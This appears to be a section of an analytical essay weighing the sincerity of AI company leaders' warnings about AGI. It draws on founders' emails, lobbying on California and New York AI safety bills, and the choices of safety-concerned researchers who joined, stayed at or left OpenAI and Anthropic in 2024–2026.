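In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money than donations would. Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one. They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had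 changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, and left its board in early 2018. That December he wrote to his former partners that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." He said they needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Musk feared the technology, but he urged its developers to spend more on it because he thought the alternative was a future controlled by Google.

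These emails are good evidence that the founders really feared a rival, because they had no need to alarm recipients who already agreed with them. But the catastrophe they feared was usually domination by one person or company rather than extinction.

Private messages can also be sales pitches. Altman wanted Musk's money in 2015, and Musk was known to fear Google's AI, so an ambitious man who didn't share that fear might have written much the same email. A diary is better evidence because the writer has nobody to persuade. Court filings quote Brockman's 2017 diary, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The line shows that he was thinking about making a fortune while he and his colleagues were deciding how to organize a laboratory meant to benefit humanity. It doesn't show that money was his main motive, and OpenAI has accused Musk of quoting the diary out of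 context.

The lawsuit also produced testimony about whether colleagues could trust what Altman told them. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

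If Sutskever's accusation was true, listeners should give less weight to both Altman's warnings and his reassurances, whatever the setting. But the accusation was about how he managed people, and it does not show that he invented his fear of AI.

The private record shows that OpenAI's founders were both worried and ambitious, which fits rationalization better than insincere warnings. They really did fear what someone else would do with AGI, and each concluded that the remedy was an organization in which he would have more power. Altman's changing reasons for wanting the top job are a small example of what motivated reasoning would produce. But lawyers on both sides chose which messages to emphasize, and they were looking for damaging ones.

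### Rules that would have bound the companies

Companies write to lawmakers when a decision is close, and their letters show what they want more precisely than their essays do. California's Senate Bill 1047, the most demanding of the state bills, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned new agency and to penalize companies mainly after a catastrophe rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author the same day, arguing that it would slow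 innovation and that Congress should make such rules. Musk publicly supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI. Newsom vetoed it.

The later state laws ask for much less. The table sets them beside SB 1047.

| Bill | Main duties for the largest developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Vetoed, September 2024 |
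| SB 53, California | Publish safety policies, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Endorsed before it passed | Did not endorse; wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish safety policies, report serious incidents | Criticized an early version; welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | Signed, December 2025 |

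Musk's support for SB 1047 was better evidence of sincere concern than his signature on the 2023 letter, because xAI had its own models by then. His support is still ambiguous, since he was suing OpenAI at the time and the bill would have burdened a rival he disliked.

Anthropic's approval of SB 1047 was also some evidence of concern, since its largest rivals were fighting the bill and silence would have been easier. But Anthropic approved the bill only after legislators had removed the enforcement provisions it liked least. Its objection to those provisions doesn't show whether it was sincere, because a company can honestly believe that a new agency would write bad rules, and a leader who was rationalizing would have objected to the same provisions.

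Anthropic gave up very little by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety policy. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. People who call such laws weak therefore have a point, but outsiders can hold a company to a published policy, and whistleblowers may reveal problems that a fine would not.

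Critics accuse Anthropic of telling the public one thing and legislators another. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company presented itself as a supporter of strong oversight while opposing independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before harm occurs. The post also accuses Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, of making a clearly false claim that the RAISE Act would hurt small companies. The critics seem to be right on that point, because the version he criticized covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

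Samin alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic's representatives talk about alignment in public, but in meetings with officials sound little different from OpenAI's lobbyists on the risk from superhuman AI. He tells doubters to ask the officials. If he is right, this would be strong evidence that the warnings change with the audience. The public record can't settle whether he is right, because American lobbying reports list topics and spending but not what anyone said.

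OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considered excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, so Bores has his own reasons to complain about OpenAI. Although Brockman gave his own money, not the company's, he was funding opposition to the sponsor of a law that OpenAI would soon welcome.

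In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That is less than three hours of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, although the company was earning less in February. The donation supported rules that would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors. It also made an enemy of a well-funded industry group while Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration over military use of Claude. A desire for goodwill alone doesn't easily explain the donation, because Anthropic could have chosen a less contentious cause.

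Altman's advice to Congress has changed more than Amodei's. In May 2023 he told senators that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The Hugging Face attack in July gave the company a good reason to change its mind again. But each position also suited the politics of the time, since legislators were alarmed in 2023, impatient to beat China in 2025 and alarmed again in 2026.

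OpenAI's request for a national law is meaningful if the law is strict, because OpenAI would have to obey it. But a national law could also replace stricter state laws with a milder one. According to Bores, OpenAI had worked against mandatory audits in several states, so its position on audits in a federal bill would be a good test of whether it wants a strict law. OpenAI also risked little by asking for a law while the president was calling the danger a hoax.

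Amodei's proposal of 30 November would bind his own company more tightly than any bill in the table, because it would let regulators block a training run. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would lobby for a bill that included that power or ask to have it removed. Its dealings with lawmakers so far suggest that its concern is real but limited by a reluctance to let anyone else stop it. A careful builder and a rationalizing one would both have that reluctance. OpenAI's dealings with lawmakers fit the cheap-talk explanation better than its private writing does.

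## Safety-concerned researchers who join, stay or leave

Many researchers who build frontier systems are as frightened of them as their leaders claim to be. Samuel Marks leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI that may become more capable than its supervisors. He said in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", perhaps within a few years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he said companies keep developing it because of commercial incentives and less careful competitors. An employee who agrees with him can't stop the company or negotiate with its rivals, but still has to decide whether to work there.

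### The case for taking the job

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives the recommendation "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024). It thinks some jobs in safety research, security and governance are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk of catastrophe, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. A safety researcher inside a company can study stronger models and use more computing power than outsiders can. Someone who writes the company's safety rules can talk every day to the people who will have to follow them.

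An employee who improves one company's safety rules may also improve its rivals'. 80,000 Hours thinks the safety policy Anthropic published in 2023 led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within about a year. Employees can also object on ethical grounds by complaining, blowing the whistle or resigning. But 80,000 Hours expects that such protests usually make no difference, and advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

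80,000 Hours' later page *What should you do next?* is more urgent, telling frontier employees that they have influence that "may disappear soon". As an example, it says that OpenAI made commitments about its political activities after employees objected to those activities. The page doesn't explain why the influence might disappear, but automation is a likely reason. A company whose models did most of its research could ignore a threat to quit like the one that helped bring Altman back in 2023.

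### The case against

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at a frontier company speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours counts sales and marketing jobs among these, because a richer company can build faster. It thinks that training larger models on more data probably speeds progress the most, and that fine-tuning finished models and building products from them speed it less.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers generally regard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an alignment technique. But it also made chatbots much more useful, which brought in customers and investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers the risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

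Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring powerful AI sooner while nobody knows how to make it safe. It allows exceptions, partly because slower progress now might lead to a more sudden jump later, once the world has more computing power. It also reports the view of critics who would allow no exceptions until someone has a plan for making AI safe. According to Hubinger, Anthropic still had no such plan for superintelligence in September 2026, so these critics would tell people not to do capability research there.

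Worried researchers also make a company more credible. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation caused alarm that month, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. The safety researchers already there had helped create that reputation, and so had helped recruit someone to train more capable models.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees' views can drift towards those of their colleagues for reasons they would not have endorsed beforehand. New employees may also change their minds because they hear good arguments, and it is hard for them to tell which has happened. Pay adds to the pressure, since companies often give shares that employees earn only by staying. 80,000 Hours became more worried about these companies after the events of 2023 and early 2024 (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*).

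### What happens to the vacancy

A company head who argues that someone else would build frontier AI anyway has to guess what rivals would do, and no rival would replace his company exactly. A researcher offered a job can make a simpler version of the argument. If she turns it down, the company will probably hire its next choice, so her effect is the difference between what she would do in the job and what that person would do.

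Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher who trains new models would do 100 units of work a year and the next candidate would do 90. If the company is sure to fill the job, she adds only 10 units by taking it. If the company can't find anyone good enough for one in five such jobs, her refusal would leave it with an average of 72 units (0.8 × 90), so she adds 28 by joining. 80,000 Hours thinks high salaries and rapid hiring are signs that good candidates are scarce. It calls the replaceability argument "not that strong" and points out that a job offer is itself a reason to think a researcher would do the work better than the next person. If the work is harmful, she would then do more harm than her replacement.

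In a safety job, a worried researcher may differ from her replacement less in how much research she does than in a few rare decisions, such as the decision to warn Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose she would warn the company in 80% of the cases that deserve it and her replacement would in 60%. Their daily work might look the same, but the company would miss twice as many dangers with the replacement (40% instead of 20%).

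People who worry about catastrophe have a reason to take safety jobs and refuse jobs that make models more capable. But refusals add up in a way that no single applicant notices. If everyone who fears catastrophe stays away, the company will fill every post with people who don't fear it, and nobody there will object.

### Researchers who left, and one who stayed

The table sets out what six researchers did and what their choices are known to have cost them.

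| Researcher | Work | Choice | Known financial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy research at OpenAI | Left in 2024 and founded a nonprofit | Put about $2 million in shares at risk |
| Jan Leike | Alignment at OpenAI | Left in 2024 for Anthropic | None on record |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safety at Anthropic | Left in February 2026 | None on record |
| Joe Benton | Safety at Anthropic | Left in August 2026 for METR | None on record |
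| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Left the industry in September 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, value unpublished |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment at Anthropic | Stayed and spoke publicly | None on record |

Kokotajlo put his shares at risk by refusing to promise not to criticize OpenAI. The company had been financially pressuring departing employees to sign such promises, and it dropped the practice after a public outcry in May 2024. He may therefore have kept his money, but he refused before knowing that. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander.

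In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about such agreements. According to The Hill, they wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. They also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who spoke out, and to set up an anonymous way to warn regulators (New York Post, 2024). Six of the 13 withheld their names.

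Leike co-led the team to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. When he resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had come second to products at OpenAI. He soon joined Anthropic and was still there in July 2026. His move shows that he thought Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI and still considered it worthwhile to work at a frontier company.

Less is known about Sharma's reasons. Business Today says only that they were similar to Coxon's. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal, describes a safety researcher, evidently Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in the year to take up poetry and warned that the world was in peril. Such a broad warning is little evidence of whether he thought Anthropic in particular was doing harm.

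In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but he doubts that politicians will act while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies. So he decided to join METR, the nonprofit that later measured how fast Anthropic was speeding up. According to the Cyprus Mail, he told Reuters that there was "no way to oversee" the models at the scale companies were training them.

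Benton's old job was in safety, the kind of work that 80,000 Hours recommends, so thinking he could reduce the risk more from outside was reason enough to leave, even if he didn't think his own research was harmful. He was also explaining why his new employer's work matters, which gave him some reason to stress how little outsiders know.

Coxon, by contrast, did pretraining research, which makes models more capable and which 80,000 Hours thinks probably contributes most to acceleration. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Yet he said in *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He objected that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners" sooner or later. He had come to think that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly unless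 governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his resignation thread. In it he called entering the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course. He thought there was a better one, because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely. But he said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers not to accept "it's happening anyway" as a reason to carry on with their work.

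In a post the next day that included his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but added that Anthropic was "trying its best". In a second post, he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement.

CBS News called Hubinger Anthropic's Alignment Science Lead, but Hindustan Times reported, citing his LinkedIn page, that he leads the alignment stress-testing team. He used the latter title when he signed an open letter in July. He was certainly still at Anthropic in September, because he wrote about the company as "we". Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger means what he says and was working on these problems long before anyone could make money from large language models.

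Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents Coxon and Hubinger as judging the same argument differently. Coxon no longer thought the threat from careless rivals justified the work, and Hubinger still did. That may be true, but their jobs could explain equally well why one left and the other stayed. Coxon trained new models and Hubinger looked for flaws in their alignment, so they could reasonably have made different choices even if they held identical beliefs about AI.

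Coxon and the Anthropic employee who confirmed his warning each made the other more effective. Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios reported that the warning then became "vastly more explosive" because someone still working at Anthropic confirmed it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days. Anthropic could replace Coxon's work on pretraining, but his explanation for leaving probably had far more effect than any research he might have done there that autumn.

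Paul Christiano returned to OpenAI in the week Coxon resigned, joining its board and safety committee. He had left in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later put the odds of doom at 50/50 soon after AI reaches human level. A director can question the chief executive and vote to replace him, so Christiano's return is a much better example of seeking influence from inside than taking a job as one researcher among hundreds.

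### The employees' letter

Six weeks earlier, Coxon, Hubinger and Leike had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

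On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter. They included 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Recruiters and sales staff signed as well as researchers. Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

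Most of these people gave up very little by signing. They were asking for the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), so nobody had to slow down when they signed. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may only have wanted privacy, but others probably thought signing could hurt them. In 2024 almost half of the 13 signers stayed anonymous, but they were accusing their employers of silencing critics, which was riskier.

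Because the companies endorsed the letter, it is weak evidence that employees disagree with their leaders. It is better evidence about whether a slowdown is possible. A leader who says his rivals will carry on regardless must account for the senior scientists at those rivals who publicly asked for a way to slow down. Mowshowitz said the letter made him noticeably more hopeful, partly because it showed how much support such a request could attract. But far fewer people signed from Google and Meta than from Anthropic, which is much smaller, and nearly all the signers came from four companies, none of them Chinese.

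### How much a resignation reveals

Reports can easily exaggerate how much money Coxon gave up by leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. Alexander says Coxon was probably giving up millions of dollars, but most of that would have been payment for years of work he hadn't done yet. Suppose his grant was worth $4 million, earned evenly over four years. By leaving two months before he could keep any shares, he would have lost $500,000. To earn the other $3.5 million, he would have had to spend another three and a half years doing work he thought might kill everyone.

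Half a million dollars would still be a lot to give up for a belief he didn't hold. He also kept shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments imposed the limits he wants. Both facts make it very likely that he believes what he says. Mills contrasts him with researchers who quit over safety after years at their companies, presumably with their shares secured. Those researchers may have been just as worried, but their departures are weaker evidence of concern.

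Coxon's financial sacrifice, like Kokotajlo's refusal, reveals much less about the leaders, since an employee can sincerely believe a leader who is exaggerating. His testimony is more useful here. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, the public warnings understate what leaders believe, whereas critics who call the warnings marketing suppose they exaggerate it. Coxon didn't name these people, so nobody can check his claim, but he had worked at both companies and no longer had Anthropic shares to protect.

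Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. This first-hand account supports Amodei's claim that people at Anthropic reason this way about rivals. But Coxon also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead, which sounds like rationalization.

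The motives of researchers who stay are harder to determine. Benton says many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building and feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Others may have heard good arguments for building. Staff could also seem more persuaded than they are because critics leave at a higher rate. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it does more harm than good. Each year, half of the remaining critics leave, along with 5% of the other researchers. After two years, critics make up about 11% of those left from the original group, down from 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. A leader would be wrong to take this growing agreement as a sign that he was right, especially if people who objected had also stopped applying.

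Money may account for some of the silence. Employees who leave can keep the shares they have earned, as Coxon did at OpenAI, so only the shares they haven't yet earned give them a financial reason to stay. But many at Anthropic can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, which gives them a reason not to alarm investors. If resignations over safety become much more common and much more public soon after that, with no new incident to explain the change, money probably explains much of the earlier silence.
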